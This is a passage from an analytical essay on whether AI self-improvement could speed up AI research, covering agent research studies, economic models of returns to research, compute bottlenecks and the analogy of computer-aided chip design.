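Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a model close to release, using Claude Sonnet 5 agents to post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, it came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours. This was a study and did not produce the released model. Better behaviour does not necessarily make a model a better researcher, so such improvements could be valuable without speeding up the self-improvement loop.

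### Research questions without a score

In all these cases, agents could measure whether a change had helped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents without that advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and members of the original research teams graded the results as conference reviewers would. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and a separate budget for experiments.

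The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with a fault in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours on little evidence, then wrote a paper claiming that no approach of the required kind would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

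Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, and most of the failures recurred. Two questions are a tiny sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The organisers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's ability to do this kind of research. None of this makes the papers look better than they were, but it limits how far the result applies to other questions and later models.

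Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, compared the person's next step with one suggested by an AI model. It rated the suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the person had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

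How much this weakness matters depends on how AI companies make progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier work is answering open-ended questions and how much is raising a known score. If most of it is raising known scores, agents could speed it up considerably without writing a good research paper.

### Has AI found a new design principle?

The strongest counter-example so far is *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), in which Liu, An and colleagues asked agents to redesign part of a language model. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as the text goes on.

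The team consisted of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with notes on a different scientific field. Over 80 rounds, they proposed designs, other agents reviewed and programmed them, and the surviving designs were trained at about 150 million parameters. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, an existing human design. At 1.3 billion parameters and with the same training compute, it outperformed Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from a text.

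This is a real change of architecture, and agents supplied the idea. But people chose the starting design, which parts the agents could change and how to measure success. The result is more like le Bourgeoys's flintlock, which recombined and refined known parts, than the percussion lock. Two model sizes are also too few to show whether the advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

*FreeEvolve* (2026), another study from the same month, automates more of the search process. Its agents run their own campaigns to improve the software around a model, without a fixed procedure designed by people, while the model itself stays the same. In four environments, the agents matched or exceeded human-designed procedures, and they got better at running campaigns with experience.

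| Work | Who set the goal | Gain | Use in a later AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini | Google | 1% less training time | Yes |
| Anthropic's training-code exercise | Anthropic | Small model's code 52 times as fast | None reported |
| A-Evolve-Training | A public contest | Score from 0.80 to 0.86 | None reported |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 30% on its own evaluations | Yes, in the model's working software |
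| Automated alignment researchers | Chen and colleagues | Less of all ten unwanted behaviours | Trial on an early Opus 4.8 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Liu and colleagues | Better than its parent design | None reported |

The largest gains come from tests, while the clearest gain in a working frontier model is 1 per cent. None of these changes is a new principle as important as the transformer.

The lack of a known example is weak evidence that AI cannot find a change whose value grows with scale, because people rarely find one either. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two from an eleven-year period. If such discoveries occur at random at that rate, AI systems as productive as the whole human field would have had about a three-in-four chance of making none in the 17 months between AlphaEvolve's announcement and October 2026. A company might also keep such a discovery secret.

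The way agents search may cause them to miss large improvements, though. They usually experiment on small models, where each run takes little compute, but the most valuable human inventions showed only modest gains at that size. Agents that keep whatever works best on a small model could discard an invention as valuable as the transformer.

Favaro and Clark argue that AI can speed up progress without paradigm shifts, which they say come years apart. In between, they write, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. Gundlach and colleagues' figures partly support this, because the transformer delivered most of its benefit only as companies enlarged their models. But they also show that all the smaller design changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. If that is typical, automating refinement would use up the gains from the current design sooner, and further progress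 would then depend on more compute, better data or a new idea.

### From a faster task to faster research

Anthropic's factor of 52 measures how much faster the finished program runs on one task. It does not mean that research becomes 52 times as fast, because research speed depends on how long people and machines take to get from a question to a reliable answer. Training code at a leading company is also likely to be much closer to its maximum speed than the code in the exercise.

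Suppose, however, that every training run in a laboratory did become 52 times as fast. The benefit would depend on how much of the research time had gone on waiting for those runs. If that share is $s$ and the runs become $k$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of research time spent on training runs | Runs 3 times as fast | Runs 52 times as fast |
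|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 |

At a share of 50 per cent, the whole advance from 3 to 52 raises the pace of research by less than a third.

The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work. If runs were 52 times as efficient, researchers would do many more and might replace careful thought with trial and error, as the alignment agents did. The real gain could then be larger than the one in the table, at least for questions that trial and error can answer.

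Better algorithms may also need more hardware before they raise capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an extreme version of the scale effect, in which a better algorithm raises capability only while there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, even if automated researchers suddenly made algorithms much better, capability would rise only as fast as the company could add chips.

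## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

A self-improvement loop speeds up if AI raises research output faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists compare these two rates with a simple model, and several recent forecasts of self-improvement use a version of it.

### A model with two exponents

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and let $R$ be the research input, meaning the amount of work that researchers do. In the model, the growth rate of software is

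$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 62 per cent. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $S$ halves the growth that the same research effort produces.

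Now suppose AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $R$ is proportional to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$\frac{S^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}} = S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth speeds up as software improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research, and the loop accelerates when $r$ is above 1, grows exponentially when $r$ is exactly 1 and fades when $r$ is below 1. (In Ord's equation for growth, the power $p$ equals $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so $r$ is above 1 exactly when $p$ is.)

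For example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 times as long if $\lambda$ is 1.2 and about 1.23 times as long if $\lambda$ is 0.7.

| Doubling | Months if $r$ = 1.2 | Months if $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 18.2 |
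| Fourth | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All six | 52 | 129 |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings take a total of $12/(1-2^{-0.2})$, or about 93 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. In the fading case, software keeps improving without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take less than six years in the accelerating case and about thirty in the fading case.

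A loop can speed up or fade through identical small steps, so the size of the steps alone isn't enough to tell which is happening. If every improvement raises efficiency by 1 per cent, a doubling takes about 70 improvements whatever the value of $r$. During the sixth doubling, an improvement arrives on average every 2.6 days in the accelerating case and every 15 days in the fading case.

The value of $r$ determines whether a loop accelerates, but not how sharply. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.6 and $\beta$ to 0.5 gives the same $r$ as a $\lambda$ of 1.2, and is more conventional because $\lambda$ is usually no higher than 1. With these values, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years instead of less than eight.

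### Fast progress from a fading loop

A loop that fades can still begin with very fast progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Research input would therefore jump before the feedback had any effect.

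Suppose software has been doubling every 12 months, and automation then multiplies research input by 100. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 1, the pace rises about 25-fold, and the next doubling takes about 16 days. Each doubling after that takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. Even so, software doubles nearly nine times in the first year, and the pace stays above its old level for more than four and a half years.

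That first year would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even though $r$ is well below 1 and the loop slows down from its first day. The example depends on the hundredfold increase being useful, which it might not be if the automated researchers have to wait for experiments.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate $r$ from the period when people did nearly all the work. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate $g_R$ and software improves at a steady rate $g_S$. Software growth stays constant only if the extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$ and

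$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_R}$$

If software efficiency doubled every eight months while research input doubled every ten, for instance, $r$ would be 1.25.

Eth and Davidson compare software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so $r$ is probably above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists it with four other estimates. Ho and Whitfill made two of these, one for language models and one for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made another for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one for computer chess.

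| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields together | – | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Any estimate that measures research input by counting people is also too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Some of the progress in AI came from rapid growth in the compute researchers had for experiments, and dividing progress by the growth in staff alone credits that part to people.

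### Generation time and the limits of explosive growth

The figure of 93 months comes from treating improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went straight back into research. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. The time for one full turn of the loop is called its generation time, and Ord shows that this time determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date.

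Suppose a system starts at a capability of 1, and each generation adds the square of the current level. Over the first five generations, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each generation takes three months, this growth takes fifteen months, and capability is still finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, where $\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2$ and time is measured in generations, capability becomes infinite at the end of the first generation, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

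Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
2. Capability grows without any upper limit as the generations go on.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many generations finish before some date, and if capability has no upper limit, it passes every level by then.

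The generation time therefore has to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows slowly but without limit, passing ten years after about 12,400 generations, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each generation adds. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within two years, and capability becomes infinite even if each generation adds only one point. Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own designers works the same way, because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

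A shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that a self-improvement loop is running faster, because it can shrink while the generation time stays the same. If a laboratory released one model every six months, and each improvement was larger than the last, its doubling time would fall towards zero, but it would still complete only two generations a year.

This makes room for a kind of growth that is faster than any exponential and never reaches infinity. One equation that produces it is

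$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the growth rate is $\log A$, which rises slowly as capability rises. The solution is $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$, where $A_0$ is the starting level, so the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical.

Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. If there are $A$ AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to $\log A$ because they learn a little from one another's work, then their total contribution is proportional to $A\log A$. He admits that in continuous models this kind of growth occurs only within a very narrow range of conditions, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push a loop out of that range. But if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

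He thinks a minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining run (the first and longest stage of a model's training) takes months. An agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software it works through, but that loop soon runs out of improvements if the model inside stays the same.

If each generation multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a faster exponential, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. If each generation improves capability by 50 per cent and the generation time falls from a year to a month, yearly growth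 rises from a factor of 1.5 to 130.

Ord's result means the accelerating case above no longer has to become infinite by a particular date, but it would still accelerate. A loop with an $r$ of 1.2 and a minimum generation time of three months would keep speeding up as long as $r$ stayed above 1.

The result also limits what any estimate of $r$ can prove. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that could be the start of a hyperbola or of a curve that never becomes infinite. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has observed. Ord regards an estimate above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report these times.

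### Compute as a bottleneck

The simple model assumes that AI labour can keep raising research output on its own. But researchers also need compute to run experiments, and a loop based on software alone does not add chips. Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity formula. With $K$ for experiment compute and $L$ for research labour, human or artificial, research output is

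$$F = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $a$ measures the importance of compute, and $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is positive, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is negative, each input is a bottleneck for the other.

With equal weights and a $\rho$ of −1, the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{L}}$$

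With one unit of each input, output is 1. If labour then increases while compute stays fixed, the term $1/L$ shrinks towards zero and output rises towards a limit of 2. Unlimited AI labour would therefore at most double research output.

| AI labour | Output if $\rho$ = −1 | Output if $\rho$ = −0.2 | Output if $\rho$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
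| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

A negative $\rho$ always puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high enough to support a large burst of progress. At $\rho = -0.2$, it is 32 times the starting level. The three columns are also very similar at first, so we would learn little from doubling labour about the effect of increasing it a hundredfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a software-only loop. If labour can readily replace compute, the loop accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1, as in the simple model. If $\rho$ is zero and the weights are equal, doubling the labour raises output by only about 41 per cent, so $r$ has to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate. If $\rho$ is negative, the loop cannot keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did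 get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then tried to measure how replaceable compute is, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, is above 1 when the inputs can replace each other and below 1 when each is a bottleneck. They estimated it from how the companies changed their compute per employee as wages and compute prices changed.

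The two estimates of $\sigma$ conflict. Measuring compute as raw calculation gave 2.58, so labour could easily substitute for compute. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

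The difference arises because frontier models kept growing. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But an experiment near frontier size needed more compute every year, so its price rose faster than wages. Companies paid for those experiments anyway, as they would if their researchers could not do without them.

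Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

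The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowered it from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, a value at which compute is a bottleneck rather than something research labor can replace. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but the difference between 0.89 and 1.49 is decisive for a software-only explosion.

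Eth and Davidson think a software loop could get around the limit on compute. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers could run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the experiments stay the same size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if companies instead use each gain to train a more capable frontier model, the experiments and the model benefit equally, and the number of frontier-sized experiments does not change.

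Small experiments could also get around the bottleneck, as long as their results carry over to large models. If researchers' ability to extrapolate stays fixed, research needs less compute but the bottleneck remains, because the number of useful experiments stays the same. To remove it, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. That is difficult because some improvements show little benefit in small tests. Most of the transformer's advantage, for example, appeared only at large scale.

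Companies face a similar choice between shorter training runs and more capable models. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten training runs that now take months. But unless a company has more chips, it cannot use a threefold gain in efficiency to cut a three-month run to one month and also make the model more capable, so each generation arrives sooner but improves less.

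Amdahl's law also applies within the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. Such a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. The paper calls this a growth spurt. It predicts that AI will improve fastest at work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster.

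### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. It traces a gain in efficiency around the full loop and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining results from many tests into one score.

Based on the past relationship between compute and ECI, a 10 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI score by about 0.6 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, that gain increases research effort by about 10 per cent. The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, so 10 per cent more research effort produces another 10 per cent gain in efficiency. The loop then just sustains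 itself, and it would speed up if each point added more than 15 per cent.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold increase in their output, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 5 or 6 per cent, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to keep from fading.

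Several of these inputs could be wrong by enough to change the answer. According to the paper, the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' output is only part of research effort, so the real loop may be weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. The estimate also assumes that a gain in algorithms works exactly like a gain in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale give some reason to doubt this.

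The result is most sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper uses an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only pretraining, but it also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. With the tenfold figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7, so the same 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, the return is below 1.

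Naam estimates a much larger shortfall and says the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Part of the difference may come from how much people believe engineers' reports. Technical workers in a METR survey reported an uplift of between 1.4-fold and twofold. If those figures replace Anthropic's fourfold one in the same calculation, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

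Naam also argues that tests make AI look better at research than it is. On OpenAI's internal research tasks in the first seven months of 2026, its models achieved an 80 per cent success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from ECI scores, he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol achieves the same rate on METR programming tasks that would take a person around four hours, 16 times as long. He accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. The gap is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but it doesn't measure the strength of the feedback, because a system that needs frequent help can still make its users much faster.

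He doubts that even a fully autonomous loop would avoid diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. In the simple model, full automation makes research input depend on software but doesn't raise $r$.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli argues that the simple model omits a second condition, because it treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Under that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

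A software-only explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, and the population of automated researchers stops growing. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both returns have to be above 1.

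For efficiency, Tadepalli gets a return of 1.07 by dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. After allowing for how much the unautomated tasks slow the rest, he gets a return of 3.45.

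Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of them, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both together in 49 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Two other results are more informative. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, and knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

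Estimates of that rate differ enormously. Tadepalli combines four of them, and dividing each by the same growth in research staff shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly gain | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to pretrain language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
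| Compute needed to recognise images | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues. If they are right about scale, the other rows may overstate what a loop could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters for a software-only explosion. But only the first row directly measures the cost of running a model rather than training it, and that cost determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. The first row is based on a few models over a short period.

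The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can't be used to test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. The growth rates come from different years. Because Tadepalli counts only tasks that people can already do, the model treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker. This could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

The capability estimate of 3.45 may be less secure than it looks. It depends on how fast the time horizon grows, not on how long it is, so a short horizon on real research tasks would not by itself be a problem. But Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to its average for the whole seven months, whereas a horizon that doubled every 131 days would have roughly tripled over that period. If the horizon for real research has hardly grown, the capability condition could fail as well. Seven months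 of data from one company are too little to establish that growth has been so slow, particularly if researchers gave the models harder tasks as the models improved.

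## Did computers that help design computers speed up their own progress?

Estimates of the AI loop's strength rest on only a few years of data. Chip design has a much longer record, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Each generation of chips runs the software that helps produce the next. People still direct the work, so the loop is only partial.

### What doubled

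Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is an observed trend and not a law of nature. In its original form, it refers to the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubling over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the doubling time for computer processors at about two years since 1971. They give the growth rate as 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is a rise of about 41 per cent from one year to the next. Thorstad's transistor counts fit this well, since they imply 25 doublings in the 50 years to 2022.

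People also use the name "Moore's law" for the growth of computing power. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten said computing power doubles every 18 months. Its growth can differ from the growth in transistor counts, because extra transistors make a computer faster only if designers find a good use for them.

Computers help design new chips by simulating them, which lets engineers test a design long before a factory makes the chip. In 2009 Intel had 64,000 servers for chip design, about 80 per cent of all its servers, according to *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009). Each chip design needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Each complex layer of the chip then needed 16,000 to 23,000 more jobs to correct the pattern that light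 would print on the silicon.

These servers used Intel's own processors, the newest of which ran simulations up to 13 times as fast as the company's earlier single-core models. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's design engineers were running more than 308 million jobs a week by 2025.

### Decades of recursion without an explosion

Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence, argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that this kind of feedback is already the intelligence explosion. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. In his view, people and machines together form a self-improving system in which machines gradually take over more of the work. For example, programmers once wrote machine code and managed memory by hand, but software now does most of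 that.

Tyler doubts that progress will suddenly speed up when people are no longer involved. He expects that machines will already be writing most of the code by then, and that people will have been reviewing it less and less often as their confidence grew.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 passage in which Ramez Naam uses Intel as an example of a self-improving superintelligence. He calls it that because its people and computers together can do things no individual could. Faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations, and its design software takes over more work from the hundreds of people on each project. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Naam concludes that positive feedback usually runs into negative feedback that slows it down.

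But a company's growth is a poor measure of technical progress. Sales can slow because a firm already has most of its market, even while its chips keep improving on schedule. The steadiness of Moore's law is better evidence for Naam's conclusion.

Vinding adds that removing one bottleneck exposes others. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Producing more of both takes the whole economy, and people and machines are already working on that.

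Felten calls Moore's law the best historical analogy for an intelligence explosion. Computing power grew roughly ten-billion-fold, and the effect on society was large but gradual. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of turning computing power into things people value, such as better health. However, a self-improvement loop could run very fast without producing those benefits.

His other argument applies to the loop itself. Designing better machines might bring the same diminishing returns as computer chess. Suppose a machine's ability to improve its successors grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, $A$:

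$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\log A$$

Intelligence then grows roughly like $t\log t$, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thinks such diminishing returns are very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

### Intel's engineers with computers from 1998

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that chip design was hardly a feedback loop. He names Tyler as representing the opposing view, that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers already use computers. Tyler replied in the comments that he had not put it quite like that, but would happily defend the position.

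Yudkowsky compares the chip industry to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His past earnings have raised his present earnings, but if he spends the $500, his cumulative earnings still grow in a straight line, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, his holding would grow by 4 per cent a year. One way to tell these cases apart is to give him an extra $10,000 and see how much his later earnings rise.

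The equivalent test for Intel is to change the computers its engineers use. Suppose that in 2008 they had only machines from 1998, or had machines from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they couldn't learn how the machines worked. Yudkowsky expected that in both cases "not all that much happens", and that the doubling time might change from 18 months to 19 or 17. If so, better computers had little effect on the pace of chip progress, and the record provides little evidence about a loop in which they would have a large effect.

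His guess implies a very weak feedback loop. Ten years of doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 100. If that hundredfold increase shortens the doubling time by only one month, each doubling speeds up progress by less than 1 per cent. Over 25 doublings, progress would speed up by about 24 per cent in total, which would be hard to see on a chart covering half a century.

A reader called Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed, saying that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers used simulations to find the circuits that limited a chip's speed, and more accurate simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel could not simply replace a few fast processors with many slow ones, because software that divides its work among many processors was hard to write and harder to change. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future,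 Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how heavily chip design depended on physical simulation.

But Jed's estimate was for design, whereas Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. That number depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes physical experiments. Faster computers would not speed up many of these experiments, so Jed conservatively assumed no effect on process development. Intel would then have used the extra computing power to try more radical designs with about the same number of transistors. On his account, design could speed up enormously while Moore's law continued at much the same pace.

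Slower computers might also lengthen the design cycle far more than faster ones would shorten it. Suppose an 18-month cycle includes one month of waiting for computers. Machines 100 times as fast would cut the cycle to just over 17 months, while machines 100 times as slow would stretch it to almost ten years, because the month of waiting would become 100 months. Intel could reduce that delay by buying more machines, as Yudkowsky expected, but only if its software could divide the work among them.

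Computers can therefore be necessary for chip design without determining how fast it advances. Tyler is right that nobody could design a modern processor without them, but the feedback loop speeds up progress only if better computers make the next advance arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's guess that this effect is small is plausible for transistor counts.

Tyler also objected that Intel's chips help people outside Intel, some of whom write the software its engineers use or make other parts of its computers. Yudkowsky's test would change only Intel's machines, so it would miss these effects and underestimate the feedback. But people remained the slowest step in this wider loop, because new chips did not make them think faster.

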